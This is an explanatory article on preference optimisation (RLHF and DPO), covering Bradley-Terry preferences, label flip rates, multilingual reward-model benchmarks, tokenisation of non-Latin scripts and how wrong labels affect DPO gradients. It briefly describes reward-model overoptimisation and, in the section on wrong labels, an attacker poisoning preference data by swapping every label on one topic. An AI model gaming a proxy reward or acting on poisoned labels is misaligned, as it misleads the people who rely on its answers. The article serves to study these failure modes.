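# How annotation noise and non-Latin scripts affect preference optimisation in language models

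## What are preference optimisation, annotation noise and tokenisation?

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to continue text and, usually, to follow instructions. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two answers. For example, the prompt might be "Can I drink milk that smells sour?" and the answers "No, throw it away." and "Yes, boil it first." An annotator (a paid rater, a user or, often, another language model) marks the first answer as better, so it becomes the chosen answer and the second becomes the rejected answer. Training then makes the model more likely to write the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one.

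Here is the same pair in Hindi. The prompt is "क्या मैं खट्टी गंध वाला दूध पी सकता हूँ?", the chosen answer is "नहीं, इसे फेंक दें।" and the rejected answer is "हाँ, पहले उबाल लें।" The meaning is the same, but the training data may differ in two ways. Someone else labelled the Hindi pair, perhaps with more or fewer mistakes. Labels that differ from the preference they should record are called annotation noise. The text also reaches the model in different pieces. A computer stores the English chosen answer in 18 bytes and the Hindi one in 49. A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, the units a model takes in and puts out.

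### Preferences as probabilities

People disagree about sour milk, so the usual mathematics treats a preference as a probability. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons, gives each answer y to a prompt x a numerical reward r(x, y). It then turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that an annotator picks answer 1 over answer 2:

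P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "throw it away" has a reward of 2 and "boil it" a reward of 1, the probability is σ(2 − 1), or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. In an example from *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7. Bradley-Terry then implies that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778, but the preferences of a real group of annotators need not fit this pattern.

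The older way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes its three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then train a reward model on preference pairs to score answers as a human judge would. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts the language model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But a reward model only approximates human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and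 Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained a second reward model on its labels, and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second model. Too much optimisation lowered the gold score, which represented the true objective.

### The DPO loss

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues did away with the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the origin of the method now known as DPO. The step that makes it possible is algebraic, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restates it briefly. For any given reward function, the RLHF objective has an exact best solution. Take the probability that the starting model gives to each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, this says that the reward equals β times the log of a ratio (the trained model's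 probability over the starting model's) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What is left contains nothing but language-model probabilities, and a developer can train on it directly. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ(Δ)

Δ = β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the chosen answer ("w" for winner) and y_l the rejected one ("l" for loser). The model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, gives an answer the probability π_θ. The reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, gives it the probability π_ref. The number β sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Each of the two terms in Δ is the implicit reward of one answer, and Δ is the reward margin.

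Suppose β is 0.1 and the models give the English milk pair these (invented) natural-log probabilities:

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "No, throw it away." | −20 | −19 | 0.1 × (+1) = +0.1 |
| Rejected: "Yes, boil it first." | −13 | −17 | 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 |

The margin Δ is 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or 0.474. Before training, the two models were identical, so Δ was 0 and the loss was 0.693. Training has therefore lowered the loss on this pair.

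The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it improves even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. Researchers call it "likelihood displacement" when the chosen answer becomes less likely, and in September 2026 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still listed it as a critical issue for DPO and related methods. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, tracked the effect during training. Under standard DPO, the chosen answer's reward rose briefly and then sank to about +2, while the rejected answer's reward dropped to −25. Nearly all of the large margin of 27 therefore came from the drop in the rejected answer's reward.

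Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that answer quality at first improved as the chosen answers' implicit reward fell, and got worse only past a certain point. They interpret some decline as a normal part of moving away from the reference model, and even as necessary for improvement.

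### Wrong labels and the flip rate

If the annotator had marked "Yes, boil it first." as the better answer, the two answers would swap places in the formula. Δ would be −0.5 and the loss would be 0.974, and training would push the model towards recommending boiling sour milk.

Whether a label counts as noise depends on what the dataset is for. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators would choose "No" and the other 27 "Yes". An honest "Yes" from one of the 27 is correct if the dataset records individual opinions, but noise if it records the majority view. Outsiders often can't check whether a label is noise, because most preference datasets either have a single rater per pair or are released only in aggregated form, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*.

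Theory and experiments mostly use a simpler measure, the flip rate ε, which is the share of preference pairs whose two labels are swapped. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) defines it as the probability, between 0 and 1/2, that the chosen and rejected answers of a pair are randomly swapped. At ε = 0.2, a set of 1,000 pairs contains about 200 swapped ones. At ε = 0.5, the labels are random and carry no information. Flips add to the disagreement that Bradley-Terry already allows for. With ε = 0.2, a true preference probability of 0.73 appears in the data as 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.64.

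A uniform flip rate is easy to study because an experimenter can swap a known share of a dataset's labels and retrain. Uniform noise is probably also milder than real annotation noise, where mistakes tend to cluster on pairs that are hard to judge. The value of ε should be measured for each real dataset.

### Reward accuracy and win rate

Developers mostly use two measures to tell whether the training worked. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer receives the higher implicit reward, meaning Δ is above zero. It takes little work to measure because the test answers already exist. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a human or machine judge prefers one model's answer to another's. It takes more work because both models have to write answers and a judge has to compare them.

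The two often don't rise together, and the milk pair shows one reason. Its Δ is positive, so it counts as a success for reward accuracy. Yet the trained model gives the bad answer a log-probability of −17 and the good one −19, which makes the bad answer about seven times as likely. Reward accuracy measures change relative to the reference model, which favoured the bad answer even more strongly.

Chen and colleagues therefore use a separate measure, ranking accuracy, which asks whether the model itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability. They prove that DPO ranks a pair correctly only once its loss falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the log of the ratio by which the reference model favoured the rejected answer. For the milk pair c is 7, so the loss would have to drop from 0.474 to 0.403. In their training runs few pairs made the crossing: at the point of lowest validation loss, fewer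 than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly had moved into the right order. Widely used models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most common datasets. (Length accounts for some of this. Chosen answers tend to be longer, and a longer answer has a lower total probability.)

A deeper reason is that the test pairs are fixed, while the model's own answers change during training. Training can put "throw it away" above "boil it" while shifting probability to a third answer that is worse than both and appears in no pair. Reward accuracy then improves while users get worse replies. Zhang and Ranganath require an evaluation to respect the preferences in the data and to weight each answer by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, does both.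 They also show that drawing fresh pairs from the model throughout training would not fully solve the problem, because a lower DPO loss can still come with a lower win rate.

The experiments agree with the theory. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven settings of β, with GPT-4 as judge. For DPO, they found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate. Many runs that were free to move far from the reference model peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined. Chen and colleagues saw win rate and ranking accuracy rise together early in training. Later, win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss were still improving. The models were small by today's standards and the judge was a language model, so the exact turning points may not carry over. Zhang and Ranganath's advice to choose which saved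 version of a model to keep by its win rate, not its loss, is still sound.

In theory, reinforcement learning targets win rate more directly. But when Zhang and Ranganath tested it, it performed well below what the theory predicted, and they attributed the gap to the difficulty of optimising it.

### From letters to bytes to tokens

A model assigns a probability to each token of an answer in turn, and the log-probability of the answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Δ therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. According to *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025), the first few tokens of an answer are the most uncertain and matter most for what follows, but the implicit reward counts every token equally, so the many later tokens outweigh them.

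Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to decide where to cut. Philip Gage described it in 1994 as a way to compress data, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to text. It works like this:

1. Split every word in a large sample of text into characters, with a marker at the end of each word.
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring symbols.
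3. Merge the most frequent pair into a single new symbol wherever it occurs.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of merges.

To split new text into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and then applies the merges it has learned. In a toy example with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", Sennrich and colleagues' procedure learns to join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", and "e" with a final "r". It therefore splits the unseen word "lower" into two sensible pieces, "low" and "er".

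Unicode, the standard list of the world's written characters, has about 150,000 entries in use. That is an inconveniently large starting vocabulary for a tokenizer, so many tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes instead. UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic, Greek, Hebrew or Arabic letter, and three for a Devanagari, Thai or common Chinese character. The table shows the word for "milk" in seven languages. Its last column gives the average number of bytes per character in running text, from *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025). The averages for two- and three-byte scripts are below 2 and 3 because spaces, digits and much punctuation take one byte each.

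| Language | "Milk" | Characters | Bytes | Bytes per character in running text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | milk | 4 | 4 | 1.01 |
| Russian | молоко | 6 | 12 | 1.81 |
| Hebrew | חלב | 3 | 6 | 1.77 |
| Arabic | حليب | 4 | 8 | 1.79 |
| Hindi | दूध | 3 | 9 | 2.51 |
| Thai | นม | 2 | 6 | 2.68 |
| Chinese | 牛奶 | 2 | 6 | 2.69 |

A script that uses more bytes per character does not always need more bytes to express the same meaning. Chinese uses the most bytes per character here, but its word for milk takes half as many bytes as the Russian word.

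### Script, data and tokenizer

Discussions of "non-Latin languages" tend to conflate a language's script, the amount of training text available in it, and how efficiently the tokenizer encodes it. These often coincide, but they are separate properties of the language and the model.

A text's script determines how many bytes it has before merging, but merging can remove most of the difference between scripts. In Land and Arnett's tests with a tokenizer trained on many languages, Russian started with 1.81 bytes per character and English with 1.01. After merging, Russian needed 0.231 tokens per character and English 0.215, a difference of less than 8%. Hebrew started with slightly fewer bytes per character than Russian but ended with 0.415 tokens per character. Some of that higher figure probably reflects Hebrew spelling, which omits most vowels, so each character carries more information.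 Comparisons between languages more commonly use fertility, the average number of tokens per word.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer's design, even when the script and training data stay the same. Before BPE begins, most tokenizers split text into chunks by a fixed rule, and BPE cannot merge across chunks. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4 splits Hindi words at their vowel signs. The word दूध has such a sign in the middle, so its three characters can never become one token. When Land and Arnett used the newer GPT-4o rule instead and trained on the same text, Hindi fell from 0.506 to 0.325 tokens per character, a drop of more than a third, while English hardly changed.

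A language's script doesn't determine how much text is available. Chinese, which uses a non-Latin script, has an enormous amount, while Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, has rather little. The text used to learn the tokenizer's merges can also differ from the text used to train the model. Adding Hindi to the tokenizer's sample shortens Hindi sequences, while adding it to the model's training text improves the model's Hindi, and a developer can do either without the other.

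## How often are preference labels wrong, and are they worse outside English?

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) put the noise in popular datasets such as HH-RLHF at more than 25%. HH-RLHF is a public collection of English preference pairs from Anthropic, whose raters compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Im and Li take the 25% figure from Yeh and colleagues (2025) and Wang and colleagues (2024), and don't explain how either group identified wrong labels.

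A 25% disagreement rate can imply different flip rates ε, depending on what was compared. If 25% of labels differ from trusted labels, ε is 0.25. If two annotators label the same pairs and disagree on 25% of them, ε is only about 0.15, because either annotator could have made the mistake (with independent mistakes, they disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is 0.25 when ε is 0.146). If 25% of labels go against the majority view, ε could be zero, because the annotators in the minority may simply hold a different opinion.

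So a developer who needs a value for ε can't simply copy a published noise rate. They also can't simply use the flip rate from AI relabelling that reverses about half of a dataset's human labels, because it shows that the AI and the annotators disagree but not which of them is wrong.

### Mistakes, near-ties and differences of taste

Im and Li use two mathematical models of noise. In the first, every label has the same probability ε of being flipped. In the second, the chance of a wrong label depends on how close the two answers are in true reward. The label favours answer 1 with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/ω), where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards and ω sets the annotators' uncertainty. At ω = 1 this is the plain Bradley-Terry model, and as ω grows, the labels come closer to coin tosses. The table shows how often the label favours the worse answer in each case.

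| Gap between the true rewards | Random flips, ε = 0.2 | Uncertain annotators, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 44% |
| 1 | 20% | 38% |
| 4 | 20% | 12% |
| 8 | 20% | 2% |

Real annotators probably make both kinds of mistake, but careful annotators' mistakes should look more like those in the right-hand column. Disagreement between annotators on a close pair may not be an error, since either answer would do.

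Neither model covers mistakes that depend on what an answer contains, such as habitually picking the longer or more cautious one. Such habits are hard to separate from taste. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is a multilingual test for reward models, and native speakers checked some of its labels. On safety questions, the speakers sometimes preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Gureja and colleagues classed these choices as annotation errors because the safety questions test whether a model prefers the harmless answer.

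In one of their examples of disagreement with a native speaker, an Indonesian prompt asks what happens to someone who deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. One answer declines to discuss it, and the other warns of serious complications and even death. Choosing the warning is an error if the annotation guidelines require a refusal, but otherwise it is a defensible preference that many people would share.

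Some wrong labels are deliberate. An attacker would probably concentrate on one subject rather than swap labels at random, so a low average flip rate can be misleading. If a dataset has 1,000 pairs, 20 of them about spoiled food, and the attacker swaps all 20, the flip rate is only 0.02, but every label on spoiled food is wrong.

### Translated labels

Developers who need preference pairs in Hindi or Korean usually translate English pairs and keep the English labels, have a model label answers in the new language, or hire native speakers. Translation is cheap, but a pair can stop making sense once translated and still keep its label.

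Translation can invalidate preference labels, as M-RewardBench shows. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English test with 2,985 human-checked pairs, into 23 languages. One English prompt asked for two rhymes for "moon", and the chosen answer was "Soon, Loon". In most languages the translated words won't rhyme, so the label no longer indicates which answer is better. Another pair depended on an unnecessary comma in an English sentence. The team removed such pairs, along with coding tasks that translate badly, and kept about 2,870 pairs per language.

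They also showed native speakers of three languages a sample of the translated pairs, with the two answers in random order, and compared the speakers' choices with the labels carried over from English.

| Language | Script | Agreement before clean-up | Agreement after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 80.0% | 98.0% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | Latin | 86.7% | 95.3% |

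Before the clean-up, between 13% and 20% of the carried-over labels differed from a native speaker's choice. Spanish had the most disagreement, so these three languages give no evidence that translation makes labels less reliable in non-Latin scripts. The percentages in the second column probably overstate agreement. Most of the disagreements were over safety choices like the ones above, and the team settled them by conferring with the annotators and updating the labels, so the later figures are not an independent check.

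Poor translation can also make a correct label harder to recover. In Gureja and colleagues' tests, reward models scored 1 to 3 points higher on Google's translations than on those of NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. Their test, MM-JudgeBench, covers 25 languages and measures how well models judge pairs of answers about images. They translated it with Gemini 3 Pro, then repeated part of the evaluation with two weaker translators. The accuracy of the judge Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8% to 64.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and to 58.1% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The judge, the images and the original English pairs stayed the same, so worse translation alone lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

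### Labels from reward models and judges

If a labelling model picks the better answer in 80% of test pairs, and the training pairs are about as hard, its labels will have a flip rate of roughly 0.2. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model on M-RewardBench in 2024, averaged 83.5% across the languages, so on the same assumption it would have mislabelled about one pair in six.

Generative judges, ordinary language models that read both answers and name the better one, lost an average of 3 points of accuracy outside English. Classifier reward models, the kind that RLHF uses, lost more than 8, as did DPO-trained models that score answers by their implicit reward. The ten best models lost an average of 6.2 points on ordinary chat but only 2.3 on reasoning, where answers are more clearly right or wrong. Two of the ten lost more than 20 points on chat.

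An average can also hide changes in individual labels. Gureja and colleagues compared each model's choice on a translated pair with its choice on the English original. No model made the same choice in every case. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B, but its choices agreed less between languages. A developer who uses one judge to label the same pairs in several languages will therefore get some contradictory labels, even if accuracy is similar in each language.

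Many judges also favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Laskar and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and measured the difference in accuracy. For the open models in the InternVL-3.5 family, the average difference was 15.8 points in English and 31.2 in other languages. For Gemma 3 it rose from 5.1 to about 10, and for Qwen3-VL from 11.0 to 14.4. These errors follow a pattern, so a single random flip rate describes them badly. A developer can catch them fairly easily by running both orders and discarding the pairs on which the verdict changes. Other errors, such as those from judging a non-English answer against an English reference answer, are harder to spot.

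A strong judge model can come close to human opinion. Laskar and colleagues had no human preferences for their questions about charts, so they used GPT-5's verdicts as the labels. When three people with technical backgrounds checked 300 samples, at least two agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5% of them. This supports the labels overall but does not give an error rate for each of the 25 languages.

### Does script explain the difference?

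Gureja and colleagues reported that reward models scored highest on Latin and Cyrillic scripts, at close to 67.5%. The models also scored about 67.5% on the Sino-Tibetan language family, which in this test means Chinese. This suggests that a non-Latin script alone is not enough to cause more errors.

However, some of the averages in their text do not match their full results. Arabic has the lowest score in the text, 62.8%, but its full results average 66.1%. The table below shows the average of all 23 models' published scores for selected languages.

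| Language | Script | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Latin | 70.5% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 69.4% |
| Chinese | Chinese characters | 68.1% |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 67.9% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 67.4% |
| Korean | Hangul | 66.2% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 66.1% |
| Turkish | Latin | 65.6% |
| Greek | Greek | 65.0% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 64.7% |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 64.4% |
| Persian | Arabic | 64.1% |

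Latin-script languages tend to be near the top, but Turkish scored below Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. The amount of data does not fully explain the order either. Gureja and colleagues found that models generally did better in languages with more data, but Persian and Hindi scored about 5 or 6 points lower than Portuguese and Russian, which are in the same resource class in the earlier survey they used.

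The choice of model made more difference than either. GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, while those of Tülu 2.5 13B, a classifier reward model, ranged from 56.3% in Hindi to 75.2% in Portuguese. Both models judged the same translated pairs, so if the Hindi text had been unreadable, GPT-4 Turbo would have failed on it too.

Newer models have nearly closed the gap on this test. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, trained reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The best, with 14 billion parameters, scored 89.2% on M-RewardBench and 90.8% on the English RewardBench, a difference of 1.6 points. The model they started from, Qwen3-14B, already scored 88.5% and 89.7%, so most of the improvement since 2024 seems to have come from better general-purpose models, with multilingual training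 adding only a small part.

The 2026 results of Laskar and colleagues point the same way. GPT-5's scores average 81.5% across the 13 Latin-script languages in their image test and 81.2% across the other 12. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, the averages are 69.6% and 68.0%. Kazakh accounts for a good part of that second gap. Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 62.0% in Kazakh, and without it the gap shrinks to about 1.1 points. Kazakh appears in Cyrillic in this test, as do Russian (70.2%) and Ukrainian (69.8%), so the script is an unlikely culprit. Scarce training data is a better explanation, since Kazakh is the only language of the 25 that Laskar and colleagues class as low-resource. (Their own breakdown by script compares closed with open models, not one script with another. It also puts Bengali under Devanagari, though Bengali has a script of its own.)

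Even so, nearly all of the languages in these two tests have millions of speakers and a good deal of text online, so a small gap in the results is weak evidence about the many languages they leave out.

### English labels can beat translated ones

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found evidence that a language may not need preference data of its own, despite what the weaker models' results suggest. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. On translations of RewardBench in all four languages, the reward model trained on English beat the one trained on the test language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points on average.

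The experiment used two small multilingual models. The table shows how many points Llama 3.2 3B gained from training on English instead of the test language.

| Test language | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +7.2 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Italian | +7.6 | +6.8 | +0.2 | +9.4 | +6.0 |
| Korean | +0.2 | +0.6 | +3.4 | +12.9 | +4.3 |
| Chinese | −14.0 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +26.7 | +4.6 |

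Reasoning, which in RewardBench means mathematics and programming, accounts for most of the advantage in Korean and all of it in Chinese. On ordinary Chinese chat, the reward model trained on Chinese scored 14 points higher. Results were similar for the other model, Qwen2.5 3B, which scored 11 points higher on chat and 17 points lower on reasoning when trained on Chinese. A developer of a Chinese chat assistant should probably give the chat score more weight than the average.

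Hong and colleagues explain the overall result by how fine-tuning changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that encode a text. They gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and measured how similar the representations were across languages. Training on English kept the languages about as distinct as they were in the original model, while training on Korean made them the most similar. On this account, English preference data does less damage to what the model already knows, so more of that knowledge carries over to other languages and tasks.

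The advantage carried through to DPO. Hong and colleagues translated 10,000 prompts into each language and had Qwen2.5 7B write four answers to each. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected answers of a preference pair. Labels from the English reward model gave a better final model than labels from the target-language one in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and tied in Chinese. (A language model did the judging, so its own weaknesses in these languages affect the comparison.)

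All the non-English data in this study began as English, including the test pairs. The Korean reward model learned from machine-translated Korean and from English-language preferences. The experiment therefore compares English with translated English. It doesn't show how either would fare against pairs that Korean speakers wrote and labelled, and it can't detect differences between English and Korean speakers' preferences.

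The translated tests may also be uneven in quality. GPT-4o scored 79.8% in Chinese on M-RewardBench but 72.1% on Hong and colleagues' Chinese version, although both are based on the same English test. Its two Spanish scores were 1.5 points apart. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and they filtered the pairs differently, but neither difference obviously explains why the gap is so much larger in Chinese.

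### Labels from native speakers

Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) used no translation in *INDOPREF*. Fluent Indonesian speakers prepared 522 prompts, and five language models answered each one. Two independent groups of native speakers rated every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and picked the best answer to each prompt. The team converted these annotations into 4,099 preference pairs.

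To measure how well the two groups agreed, Wiyono and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The groups reached 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, both very high. Alpha measures agreement on the ratings from which the preference pairs came, so 0.965 does not mean that 3.5% of the preference labels are wrong. Suppose one group rates two answers 5 and 4, and the other rates them 4 and 5. The ratings are close, so the disagreement lowers alpha only a little, but the groups prefer different answers. Alpha also rises when the answers vary widely in quality, because the disagreement expected by chance is then larger.

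Native annotation has other weaknesses. Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge that they had few annotators, from a fairly narrow part of Indonesian society. High agreement among them may partly reflect a shared background, and the labels could misrepresent what other Indonesians prefer. Because Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, the dataset also can't be used to test whether annotators make more mistakes in other scripts.

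Models judge these native pairs much less accurately than translated ones. Anugraha and colleagues' best reward model scored 74.1% on IndoPref, against 89.2% on M-RewardBench. Translation may not explain the 15-point difference, because the tests also differ in how their pairs were made. IndoPref pairs up the answers of five capable models, which probably produces many close calls, while RewardBench contains many pairs with a clear winner. A fair comparison would need English pairs made in the same way as the Indonesian ones.

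The language of the judge's instructions also matters. When Wiyono and colleagues translated the instructions into Indonesian but kept the same pairs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 74.3% to 73.9%. A developer using GPT-4.1 to label these pairs could therefore have avoided about six wrong labels in every hundred by keeping the instructions in English.

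Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released a much larger human-labelled dataset, with over 40,000 samples covering science, coding and multilingual use. Reward models trained on it scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer, and beat earlier reward models by about 10 points. These scores are good evidence that the labels contain a useful signal, but they don't measure how often the labels are wrong, and they aren't broken down by language.

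Anugraha and colleagues' experiments give another reason not to judge label quality by a benchmark score. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with DPO twice, once with preferences from their own best reward model and once with preferences from a 49-billion-parameter multilingual reward model by Wang and colleagues. Their own model scored higher on IndoPref, at 74.1% to 68.4%. Yet across 23 languages, training on its labels raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4.1 mini from 39.1% to 45.2%, while training on the labels from Wang and colleagues' model raised it to 47.0%. On tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the labels from Anugraha and colleagues' model gave the better results.

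## Why does a wrong label harm preference training?

DPO updates the model most strongly on pairs whose labels contradict what it has learned so far. If the labels are right, the model has the most to learn from these pairs. But a wrong label also contradicts what the model has learned, so it causes a strong update in the wrong direction.

### How hard each pair pushes

Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to the model's parameters) determines how far each pair moves the model. The chain rule gives the gradient of the DPO loss, L = −log σ(Δ), and *P²-DPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images, sets out the steps. The slope of log σ(Δ) is 1 − σ(Δ), which equals σ(−Δ). The reference model never changes, so Δ can only change through the trained model's two log-probabilities. Together these give

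∇L = −β σ(−Δ) [∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)]

A training step moves against this slope, so it makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−Δ) is the pair's weight. It is 0.5 when the two answers have equal rewards, close to 0 when the chosen answer's reward is much higher, and close to 1 when it is much lower. The milk pair, with its margin of 0.5, has a weight of 0.38.

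Suppose training has raised that margin to 2. With the correct label, the pair has a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. With the labels swapped, the recorded pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of σ(2), or 0.88. The wrong label therefore pushes the model towards "Yes, boil it first." about seven times as hard as the right label pushes it towards "No, throw it away." The exact ratio is e^Δ, so it grows as the model improves. At a margin of 4, one wrong label cancels about 55 correct ones.

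Removing the weight isn't a simple fix. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested a version without it and found that the language model could degenerate.

### Noise puts a ceiling on the margin

A dataset usually contains many similar pairs, and their pushes partly cancel. Take a group of pairs that all have the margin Δ, where every careful annotator would pick the same answer, and swap the labels of a share ε. The correct labels push the margin up and the flipped ones push it down, which leaves

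net push = (1 − ε) σ(−Δ) − ε σ(Δ) = 1 − ε − σ(Δ)

At the start of training Δ is 0 and the net push is 0.5 − ε. With 20% of labels flipped that is 0.3, against 0.5 for clean labels, so training goes the right way at 60% of the strength. The push then shrinks as the margin grows, and vanishes at

Δ = log((1 − ε) / ε)

This ceiling is 1.39 at a flip rate of 20% and 0.85 at 30%. Above it, the wrong labels push harder than the correct ones and bring the margin back down. For example, at a margin of 2 with 20% flips, the flipped labels supply about 65% of the total push. Clean labels of this kind set no ceiling, because their push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

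When annotators genuinely disagree, the model learns a finite margin even from clean labels, and noise shrinks that margin further. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this shrinkage as a bias in the log-odds that DPO learns. The table shows the size of the bias.

| Margin that clean labels would teach | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
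| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| No limit (all annotators agree) | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

Every entry is positive, as it would be at any flip rate below 50%, so the better answer still gets the higher reward on average. The clearest preferences shrink the most. When 20% of labels are flipped, a margin of 1 keeps 57% of its size, while a margin of 4 keeps only 33%.

A smaller margin leaves reward accuracy unchanged as long as it stays positive, but it can change what the model writes. The reference model gave the bad milk answer so much more probability than the good one that, at β = 0.1, the margin has to exceed 0.7 before the good answer becomes more likely. With 30% of labels flipped, the margin's ceiling is 0.85, which is high enough. At 40%, the ceiling is 0.41, so the bad answer, to boil the milk, remains more likely even though reward accuracy counts the pair as correct.

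### Memorising wrong labels

These averages assume that the model treats similar pairs alike. A large model can also learn individual pairs, and most preference datasets have only one label for each. If that label is flipped, there is no correct label for the same pair to offset it, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the model moves further towards the worse answer.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why wrong labels are a particular problem for DPO. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another. If the pair is labelled only once, the data show a 100% preference for whichever answer the annotator chose, and the DPO loss is lowest when the other answer has a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

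This and the usual account of β are both right, because they apply to different stages of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual account, in which β balances reward against distance from the reference model. Δ is β times a change in log-probabilities, so reaching a margin of 2 on a flipped pair takes a change of 20 at β = 0.1 but only 4 at β = 0.5. At that margin, the pair's weight is down to 0.12, so it changes the model much less. A higher β therefore limits the damage in a training run of ordinary length, although the model also learns less from the correct labels. It doesn't ultimately limit the damage from a pair the model memorises.

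Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected than DPO because its separate reward model usually underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite. They mention early stopping as a partial remedy for DPO.

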